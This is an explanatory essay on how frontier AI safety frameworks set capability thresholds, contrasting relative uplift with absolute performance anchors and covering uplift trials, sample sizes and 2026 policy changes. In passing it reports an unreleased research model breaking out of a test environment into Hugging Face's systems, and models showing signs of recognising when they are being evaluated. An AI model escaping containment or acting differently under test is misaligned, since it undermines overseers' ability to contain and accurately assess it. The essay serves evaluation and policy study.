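# Relative uplift and absolute performance as anchors for AI capability thresholds

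## What a capability threshold is and what it is compared with

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish these thresholds in policy documents called frontier safety frameworks. Examples include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Most of the thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, or automating AI research itself.

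The frameworks use two kinds of anchor to define a capability threshold. A *relative uplift anchor* defines the threshold by how much a model adds to what a person or group can achieve. An *absolute performance anchor* defines it by what the model achieves by itself, compared with a fixed task or a class of people. The same model can pass an uplift threshold but fall short of a performance threshold, so whether its developer must add safeguards can depend on which anchor the developer chose.

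### The if-then structure

A framework of this kind is a set of promises that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will have certain protections in place. OpenAI picks an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, and writes a threat model, an account of how the ability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. From the threat model it derives thresholds, then tests its models against them during development and before release. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

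OpenAI gives an area this full treatment only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and the ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI therefore already compares against a world without the model when it chooses what to track, before it sets any threshold.

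OpenAI uses two levels, *High* and *Critical*. A model at *High* significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at *Critical* opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Anthropic describes the idea behind capability thresholds as "proportional". A developer does not have to strictly safeguard a model that could not do much damage, and it commits to safeguards before it has a finished product it wants to sell. But a threshold is only as good as the safeguards attached to it. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had no safeguards to name for its Critical threshold. OpenAI instead promised to halt further development until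 it had specified some.

That promise nearly applied in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a coming model, Astra, might be at Critical for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused a significant number of Astra workloads but allowed training and evaluation that met its new security rules to continue. The condition had not formally been met, because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra reached the threshold. On 1 September OpenAI decided that it did, and set out the safeguards for Critical in the same announcement.

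### Harm, threshold, test and safeguard

Discussions of these policies often confuse four things. For OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, the *harm feared* is that attacks by people outside any government become more likely and more frequent. The *threshold* is a level of help that a model can give to a person with little training. The *test* is how OpenAI finds out whether the model can give that help. If it can, the required *safeguards* are tighter security around the model, and protections against misuse before outsiders get access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two November 2026 models, has separate headings for threat modelling, evaluations and safeguards.

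Confusing a test with a threshold is a damaging mistake. A test score is evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold, and someone still has to judge how strong that evidence is. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and reached a firmer conclusion, though the threshold itself had not changed.

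A model can also meet a capability threshold despite failing a hard test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), neither GPT-6.2 model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI still placed both models at Critical for cybersecurity.

Low scores need particular care because they can result as easily from a weak test as from a weak model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. A newer worry is that models notice when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.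 He doubts that the models belong at Critical for biology, but is not so confident that they don't.

Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. That seems sensible when a test's results are no longer clear, because the developer does some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without claiming to know whether the model has crossed it.

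Crossing a threshold is also different from causing harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI research model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not designated the model as Critical, a label it first applied in September, to Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The damage fell far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the case shows that a model can do real harm before anyone has placed it above a threshold. A model above a threshold may also do no harm, if its safeguards work or nobody tries to misuse it.

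The same threshold level can require much more protection in one risk category than in another. If a model reaches High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against theft, misuse by outsiders, and the model acting against OpenAI's intentions in large-scale internal use. For High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's table of thresholds lists only security controls.

### Helping someone, or doing it alone

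OpenAI's 2025 framework uses both anchors in a single sentence, which describes a threshold as something dangerous that a model could either "help someone do" (relative uplift) or manage "on its own" (absolute performance). One shortened example of each shows the difference. The cybersecurity example follows the plain wording in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September.

| | Relative uplift anchor | Absolute performance anchor |
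|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI uses it | High, biology and chemistry | Critical, cybersecurity |
| Threshold in short | The model helps a novice to create a known threat | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| Who does the task | A person, with the model's help | The model, with tools, and no person guiding each step |
| Human tier | Novice | None |
| Compared with | What the novice could do with the tools of 2021 | A fixed task |

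The uplift column depends on the word *counterfactual*, which OpenAI uses in its full text. Counterfactual help is help measured against what would have happened without the model. If a person could have found the same instructions in a library, the model's answer adds nothing, however expert it sounds. In symbols, with S for the score on some task:

uplift = S(person + comparison resources + model) − S(person + comparison resources)

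*Comparison resources* are the tools and information the person is assumed to have without the model. Under the performance anchor, the threshold is met when S(model + its tools) reaches a fixed mark, with no subtraction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman with two years of evening classes in Finnish has to translate a tenancy agreement. She scores 40 out of 100 with a dictionary and a grammar book, and 75 when she also has an AI model. The model alone scores 78, because she makes a few of its sentences worse, and certified translators average 85. A policy sets an uplift threshold of 30 points for learners and a performance threshold at the certified translators' average. The model crosses the uplift threshold by raising her score 35 points, but its own score is 7 points below the performance threshold.

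Suppose the learner can use the free translation program on her phone when she works without the model, and that she scores 70 with it. The uplift drops from 35 points to 5, far below the threshold, although the model hasn't changed and its performance score is still 78. For a certified translator who scores 85 without the model and 88 with it, the uplift is 3 points. An uplift figure therefore means very little unless we know who the person is and what else they could use.

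The frameworks specify the "who" with *human tiers*, the classes of people named in the thresholds. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is somewhat more able than the word suggests. Other thresholds refer to experts or to a mid-career research engineer. The tier may also be an organisation, as in the threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

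Human tiers appear under both anchors, but in different roles. In an uplift threshold, the tier describes the user whose results the model improves. In a performance threshold, the tier, if there is one, is the standard against which the model's own performance is compared. For example, Anthropic's threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work refers to junior researchers only to set the level of performance required, so a model can reach it without a junior researcher using the model.

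A developer can compare a model with the resources available in a named year (a *fixed-year baseline*) or with those available on the day of the assessment, including other AI models (a *current baseline*). OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so the uplift attributed to a model isn't reduced when a rival's model already offers the same help. For AI self-improvement, the framework uses 2024 instead.

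### From the first frameworks to the versions in force

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its framework, labelled Beta, on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The developers have since borrowed from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing areas, and notes that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

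Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Version 2.0 came in October 2024. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added the threshold about state programmes and split the one for AI research in two. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that provided for regular Risk Reports on all of the company's deployed models. Version 3.1 followed within weeks to clarify a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and by July the policy was at version 3.4.

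The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, split up an older category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement kept thresholds and safeguards. A model's ability to act for long stretches without direction and its ability to survive and copy itself became research topics without their own High and Critical thresholds.

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first results on Astra, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin both described this as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, shows that the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before it continues a large training run.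 In mid-November it used the existing scale to rate the GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra also High for self-improvement. The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force.

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a long statement on safeguards, a day after the GPT-6.2 card. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and explains which protections OpenAI relies on at each stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news summary, reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures change how OpenAI handles a capable model, but nothing in the account of the three stages changes the level at which a model counts as High or Critical.

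### Two sources of strain

Both anchors reduce a model's abilities to a single judgement, above or below the threshold, but a model can be far better than people at some steps of a task and far worse at others. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI argued that an AI need not match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them". Which capabilities it must surpass, and how many, may well depend on whether a person is there to do the rest.

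The people AI is compared with also change. Novices with chatbots on their phones differ from the novices of 2021, and experts use these tools too. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, which could shift as human capabilities grow, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). People are growing more capable partly because they use AI, so such a limit could rise with the systems it is meant to restrain. What happens to each anchor when the human comparison group changes?

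## Thresholds defined by how much a model helps a person

Researchers can express uplift in chances of success as well as in test scores. For a named group of people and a named task,

uplift = P(success with the model and the comparison resources) − P(success with the comparison resources alone)

where P is the share of the group who would succeed. Suppose the task is to get a stopped mantel clock running again in one weekend, and the people have never opened a clock. With a repair manual and a search engine, 15% of them would manage it. If they also had a model, 35% would. The uplift is 20 percentage points. It would be negative if the model's advice were wrong and people trusted it over the manual.

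The uplift figure describes a group rather than any one person. Someone who repairs the clock with the model's help might have managed without it, and no study can observe the same attempt both with and without the model.

### Five blanks

Before anyone can check a model against an uplift threshold, the developer has to fill in five blanks:

1. Who are the people?
2. What task must they complete, with how much time and money?
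3. What are they assumed to have without the model?
4. How much must the model add?
5. How reliably must people succeed once they have the model?

Uplift is the difference between a person's chance of success with the model and their chance without it, while reliability depends only on their chance with the model. A model that raises beginners' chance of success from 0% to 20% provides the same uplift as one that raises it from 70% to 90%, but only the second group can be trusted to do the task well.

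A fully specified threshold for restarting a clock might require that at least half of adults who have never opened a clock can restart one in a weekend with a manual, a search engine and the model, and that this share is at least 10 percentage points higher than with the manual and search engine alone. People who disagreed about whether a model had met this threshold would at least know what evidence would settle the question.

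### How four thresholds fill them

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry specifies who is helped (novices), the task (creating a known threat) and the baseline for comparison (the tools available in 2021). It requires the help to be "meaningful" but gives no figure. The help must also "enable" novices to do the task, which could mean that most of them succeed or that one in fifty does.

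The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds compared the members' policies and identified a threshold they broadly shared. A model reaches this threshold by "significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

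Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. It applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. In earlier wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year. The current threshold for non-novel weapons doesn't specify a baseline for comparison, funding or a time limit.

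Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One covers uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as uplift to low to medium resourced actors that produces additional expected harm at severe scale, with a footnote that sets the baseline as a world without generative AI. A lower "tracked" level covers the same actors where the harm would be significant but not severe. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses each level separately.

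| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Frontier Model Forum, consensus | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds | People with limited scientific expertise | Low to medium resourced actors |
| What task | Create a known threat | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Obtain, produce or deploy a threat | Cause harm at severe scale |
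| Compared with | Tools of 2021 | Empty | Other available resources | No generative AI |
| How much | "Meaningful" | "Significantly" | "Significantly" | Additional expected harm, no figure |
| How reliably | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Even the details that the thresholds do specify differ. Three of the thresholds define the people being helped by their education, and Google's defines them by their resources. A retired chemistry professor on a small pension, for example, is low-resourced but not a novice. The tasks differ too. The Forum's version joins the stages with "or", so help with one stage could be enough, whereas Anthropic's current version uses "and". Anthropic also used "or" in May 2025. Read literally, the change makes the threshold harder to reach, since a group with a 50% chance at each of two independent stages has a 25% chance of completing both. Anthropic may not have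 intended that effect.

The size of the uplift is the least well-defined of the important parts of these thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum found that every member described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It conceded that developers must therefore use their own judgement, which makes their results hard to compare. Microsoft's levels, as the Forum recorded them, rise from "some assistance" through "meaningful uplift" to a model that "significantly lowers the barriers". These phrases rank the levels but do not specify how far apart they are, and Microsoft also changes the people and the task from level to level.

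*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same looseness in the frameworks of twelve companies. It scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

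Defining a threshold with an adjective such as "significant" can make sense because a number that a developer picks too early may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. But adjectives have a serious drawback. One developer could measure an uplift of 5 points and another 25, and both could report that it was not significant without breaking any promise.

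"Significant" is a particularly unfortunate choice because in statistics it also describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. An uplift of one point can be statistically significant in a very large trial even if it is too small to worry about, and an uplift of 20 points can fail to reach significance in a small trial.

The Forum found only two members that addressed how reliably people must be able to succeed, and neither gave a rate. Amazon required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta required that small groups could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work.

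### Difference, ratio and group size

A developer who wants to define an uplift threshold with a number instead of an adjective has to choose whether to measure uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

| Change in the chance of success | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3 times |
| 40% to 60% | 20 points | 1.5 times |

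In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for expressing uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with the model. They like the ratio because laypeople can understand it and because it has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. Anthropic has used it in its own studies.

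The ratio has some awkward properties, though. A chance of success can't exceed 100%, so a group that starts at 40% can never reach a ratio above 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that researchers should look for in a safety study, but no group that starts above 20% could reach it, however much the model helped. The ratio also depends on where a scale begins. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the graders number the same scale from 1 to 11, the same rise is from 3 to 5, and the ratio falls to 1.67 even though the difference is still 2.

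If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call an infinite ratio a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable, and say it warrants the closest scrutiny. This is sensible when there are independent grounds for thinking that people couldn't do the task without the model, but risky when the inference rests on trial data alone. If 30 people try to repair a clock without a model and all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. A single success in the group with the model would make the ratio infinite, even though there would be almost no evidence that the model had helped.

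Neither number says how many more successes there will be in the world. For that we need the size of the group:

extra successes = number of people who try × uplift

If a model raises beginners' chance of repairing a clock from 1% to 3%, and 1,000 beginners each try, there are 20 extra working clocks. If another model raises experienced hobbyists' chance from 40% to 60%, and 10 of them try, there are 2. A single threshold of 10 percentage points would cover the second model but not the first, even though the first has ten times the effect. So a developer who sets thresholds by the difference in success rates probably needs a lower one for novices, who are many, than for experts.

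The number of people who try may also change, since some would never open a clock without a model to guide them. If 1,000 people try at 1% without the model, and 2,000 try at 3% with it, successes rise from 10 to 60. The model has then added 50 successes, rather than the 20 it would have added if the number of people had stayed at 1,000. The harms that concern OpenAI at High include more frequent attacks, but the threshold doesn't account for how many people try, which affects that frequency.

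### The argument for this anchor, and the main objection

The argument for an uplift anchor has three premises.

1. A developer should apply safeguards in response to the harm that its model adds.
2. The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.
3. When people misuse a model, it adds harm by changing what they can achieve.

It follows that, for misuse by people, the threshold should sit at some difference in what people can achieve.

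The second premise is close to a definition. The first has practical support because safeguards have drawbacks. A model that refused every question about clock oil would be useless to honest repairers, and the refusal would prevent nothing if the answer is on page 12 of the manual. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its "net new" condition for choosing what to track. Google also applies it in one part of its process for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reckons that the marginal risk from its own release is probably low.

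One could still reject the first premise. Most people think it is wrong to sell a weapon to a man who has said he plans to commit murder, even if the shop next door would have sold him one. Comparing models with one another can also hide their combined effect. If each of five developers compares its model with the other four, each may find that its own adds nothing, although the five together have added a great deal. A baseline fixed before any of the models existed avoids this problem.

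The third premise limits when the argument applies. If a model completes a harmful task by itself, no person's chance of success has gone up, so the argument can't be used to decide where to put the threshold.

The most important practical objection is that the difference a model makes is very hard to observe. A developer can quickly test a model on a set of questions and repeat the test on the next model, but to measure a difference it must find out what people would have done without the model. Researchers cannot let people attempt the real tasks that the frameworks cover, so they substitute harmless or partial ones. The participants are volunteers with a few hours or days, whereas a real attacker might have a year and strong motives. The model is also likely to be out of date before the study ends, since Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large human studies can take months to plan,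 run and analyse.

Success on a substitute task may not mean success on the real one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and materials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as complexity, time and required knowledge, and trusting a substitute only if uplift on it predicts uplift on similar tasks. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a weak requirement because it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Nobody can directly check the most important prediction, from the harmless task to the dangerous one.

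The difference may still be the right quantity, since the objection concerns only how to measure it. Nobody can directly observe the lives that a seat belt law saves either. But a capability threshold is meant to make a developer act in time, and one that takes a year to check is of little use for a model due out next month. Developers get around this by relying on other evidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds, and most of the signs it lists are things the model can do, such as reasoning at expert level or troubleshooting a protocol, judged against what other resources offer. So a developer may define its threshold by uplift and then infer the uplift largely from the model's performance.

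That is reasonable only if the inference is sound, and the old method of having experts try to provoke harmful answers doesn't test it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears. The exercises rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

### How a randomised uplift trial works

A randomised trial estimates the difference by comparing two groups of people, since one person can't live the same weekend twice. A trial for the clock threshold would work as follows.

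The researchers first recruit people who fit the "who" blank and turn away anyone who has repaired clocks before. They randomly assign each person to a control group, which gets the manual and the search engine, or a treatment group, which also gets the model. Everybody has the same kind of clock and the same weekend. Graders then check whether each clock runs, without knowing which group the person was in. The estimated uplift is the treatment group's success rate minus the control group's.

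Random assignment is essential because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If people chose their own group, the most enthusiastic participants might all pick the model, and the researchers would count the effect of that enthusiasm as uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. They propose measuring this with a separate "synergy ratio", which is the score of people with the model divided by the higher of the scores that people and the model get alone. The learner of Finnish with the tenancy agreement scored 75 with the model, and the model scored 78 alone, so her synergy ratio is only 0.96 despite her large uplift.

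*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that adapts methods from medicine, economics and psychology, lists ways these trials can go wrong that are specific to AI. The most troublesome is contamination, where people in the control group use a model anyway. Suppose the true success rates for the clock are 15% without the model and 35% with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly consult a chatbot on their phones. The control group's rate rises to 20%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 20 points to 15. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look less helpful than it is.

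The same paper recommends that researchers monitor what participants use, keep to one version of the model throughout, and, where people are likely to share answers, assign whole classes or teams to the same condition. It also cautions that a model can raise scores through fluency alone. If graders mark a written plan for repairing a clock instead of checking whether the clock runs, a confident and well-organised plan may impress them even if it would not fix the clock.

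### How many people a trial needs

A trial of success rates needs far more people than one might guess. The usual approximation for the number in each group is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ depends on the trial's *power*, the chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

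Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, or 860 in all, since 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430. Even with that many people, a trial would have a one in five chance of missing a real rise of this size.

| Rise to detect | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | about 765 | about 1,270 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | about 715 |
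| 40% to 60% | about 95 | about 155 |

Detecting the change that produced 20 extra clocks among 1,000 beginners therefore takes about eight times as many participants as detecting the one that produced 2 among the hobbyists. This is a problem for novice thresholds, which ought to catch small changes among many people. Specifying a ratio doesn't help. At 95% power, detecting a fivefold rise takes about 465 people per group if the success rate goes from 1% to 5%, and 28 if it goes from 10% to 50%.

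Published studies have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how language models affect people's performance on harmful tasks. Four do not report the number of participants. Among those that do and that compared separate groups, the largest had 25 people per group and one had 8. With 25 people per group and a baseline success rate of 5%, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rises to about 34%.

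Most of these studies graded the quality of an answer instead of recording success or failure, and graded scores carry more information per person. Even so, a finding of "no significant difference" from a study this small is weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to use an equivalence test instead. The developer names in advance an uplift too small to matter, say 5 points, and may claim that the model adds nothing important only if the whole range of values compatible with the data lies within 5 points of zero. A tiny trial can't pass this test because its range is too wide.

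### The 2026 proposals

Researchers made several attempts in 2026 to replace adjectives such as "material" with rules. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom were at Amazon at the time, made the most explicit attempt in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Amazon's policy uses the term "material" uplift, and they defined "material" before they collected data.

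For "who", they required participants in most fields to have taken at least one relevant college course but not to have completed a degree in the subject. The baseline for comparison was ordinary internet search. For "how much", they required the improvement to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for multiple comparisons, and to equal at least 10% of the measure's range, or 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100%. For "how reliably", they compared experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the past success rate of real attempts.

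The researchers invited over 7,000 people and had 527 usable participants. Between four and six experts graded each written plan without knowing whether a model had helped. The researchers distinguished *generative uplift*, which is help with making a plan from scratch, from *revisionist uplift*, which is help with improving an existing plan. A measure counted as showing material uplift only if both kinds passed. The model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields but met the rule for material uplift in only one.

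These rules improve on "significant" because a reader can see how a model could have failed them. But they are biased towards finding no uplift. A malicious person needs only one of the two kinds of help, so requiring both could clear a model that is very good at one. In at least one field, the two effects were both statistically significant but in opposite directions. The 10% rule is based on a difference, so a rise in the chance of success from 1% to 9% would fall short of it. In the revisionist comparison, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, but no group revised without it, so some of any improvement may come from the extra day.

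The new proposals also differ on whether missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues think it is, so they ask for 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. Gupta and colleagues use one of the stricter corrections. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting a new claim about AI's effects only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Under that standard, detecting the rise from 5% to 10% takes about 730 people per group at 80% power and about 1,090 at 95%.

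A strict standard of evidence suits a scientist announcing that AI helps people do something, but when a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards, it makes a finding of no uplift more likely unless the trial is also larger. The guidelines reduce this problem by recommending that researchers report the size of the effect with its range of uncertainty. They also recommend describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of classifying results as significant or not, and a safety committee could act on suggestive evidence.

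The 33 guidelines come with a template for stating a result: in this population and task, access to this AI caused this change in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period. The template covers most of the five blanks but has no slot for how reliably people succeeded in the end. It would still be useful, because organisations don't agree on what "uplift" means. According to the same paper, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvement from one version of a model to the next. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

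To deal with the slowness of trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers already run on each model. Researchers would take the models that have been through human trials and fit an equation of the form

predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is a weight that shows how much uplift changes with the score on that benchmark. For a new model, the developer would use its benchmark scores to forecast uplift. It would run a human trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast passed a limit set in advance. Different fields would use different benchmarks, since the tests that predict uplift in biology may predict it poorly in computer security.

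There is little data to fit the equation to. Each trial supplies one value of uplift per model, the nine published evaluations use different tasks and measures, and data are available from only one of them. A new frontier model is also likely to score higher than any model in the earlier trials, so the forecast would have to extrapolate furthest for the models that matter most. If benchmark scores are already close to the maximum, they will barely rise even if the new model helps beginners much more. A developer that relied on such a forecast would be judging whether a model had crossed an uplift threshold by the model's own performance, with weights estimated from older models and the people who used them.

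## Thresholds defined by what a model can do alone

If developers often end up inferring uplift from a model's own performance, they could define the threshold by that performance in the first place. An absolute performance anchor does this. A model meets the threshold if

P(the model, with its tools, completes task T to standard s without human steering) ≥ r

where r is the required reliability, the share of attempts that must succeed. Suppose the task is to compile an index for a 300-page history of canals. Somebody may give the model the page proofs and ask for an index, but may not suggest headings or point out mistakes along the way. With r at 80%, the model would have to produce an acceptable index for at least four out of five books of this kind.

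### A finished task or a human standard

An "acceptable" index could mean one with an entry for every person in the book and no wrong page numbers. That makes it a fixed task, and a tester can check the result without involving an indexer. It could also mean an index as good as a professional's, which makes the standard a human tier. The tester then has to find professional indexers and measure their performance, and the result depends on how the tester selects and measures them.

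The height of an expert-level threshold depends on who counts as an expert, and AI testing has no agreed definition. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classes a cybersecurity task as expert level if it typically needs ten or more years' experience. This is a judgement about the task, since the institute doesn't report how people with that much experience scored on it. For one of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts were scientists with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work, and OpenAI measured their scores.

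The experts' working conditions matter as much as their credentials. An indexer will produce a better index with specialist software and a week than with a pencil and half an hour, so a tester can move a model from "below expert" to "above expert" just by giving the experts less time.

Experts also differ from each other. If five indexers score 40, 55, 60, 65 and 90 out of 100, their average is 62, and a model that scores 63 is above the average but below two of the five. The tester could also compare the model with the experts' pooled answers. If three experts each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time, so a model could do better than each expert and still do worse than the three together.

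Finally, cost matters, because a model might match a professional only when 64 copies work for a whole day. If that costs more than hiring the professional, reaching "expert level" is weak evidence that more people can now get an index made. Fixed tasks also need limits on cost, time and attempts, because a model with unlimited attempts will finish many tasks that it usually fails.

### OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds

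OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds use the fixed-task form, and neither threshold mentions a human tier. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning targets whose owners have added protections against attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI introduces these two routes with the word "including", so a model could presumably reach High in some other way.

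*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classes both of OpenAI's levels as capability-based, with no counterfactual specified. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold, by contrast, requires uplift that adds expected harm compared with a world without generative AI, so the paper notes that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google's. The classification is broadly right, although OpenAI's phrase "existing bottlenecks" suggests a comparison, because a model that automates something attackers' ordinary software already does hasn't removed a bottleneck.

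A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker, and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It must be able to do this for flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that the model can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

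| Wording of the first Critical condition | Requirement | Undefined |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | The model has tools | Which tools, and how much computing power |
| "all severity levels" | Minor flaws alone are not enough | Whether the model must find every level in each system |
| "many" | One system is not enough | How many |
| "hardened" | Unprotected systems do not count | How strong the protections must be |
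| "without human intervention" | Nobody steers the model | Whether a person may correct the set-up |
| No wording | None | Success rate, time and cost |

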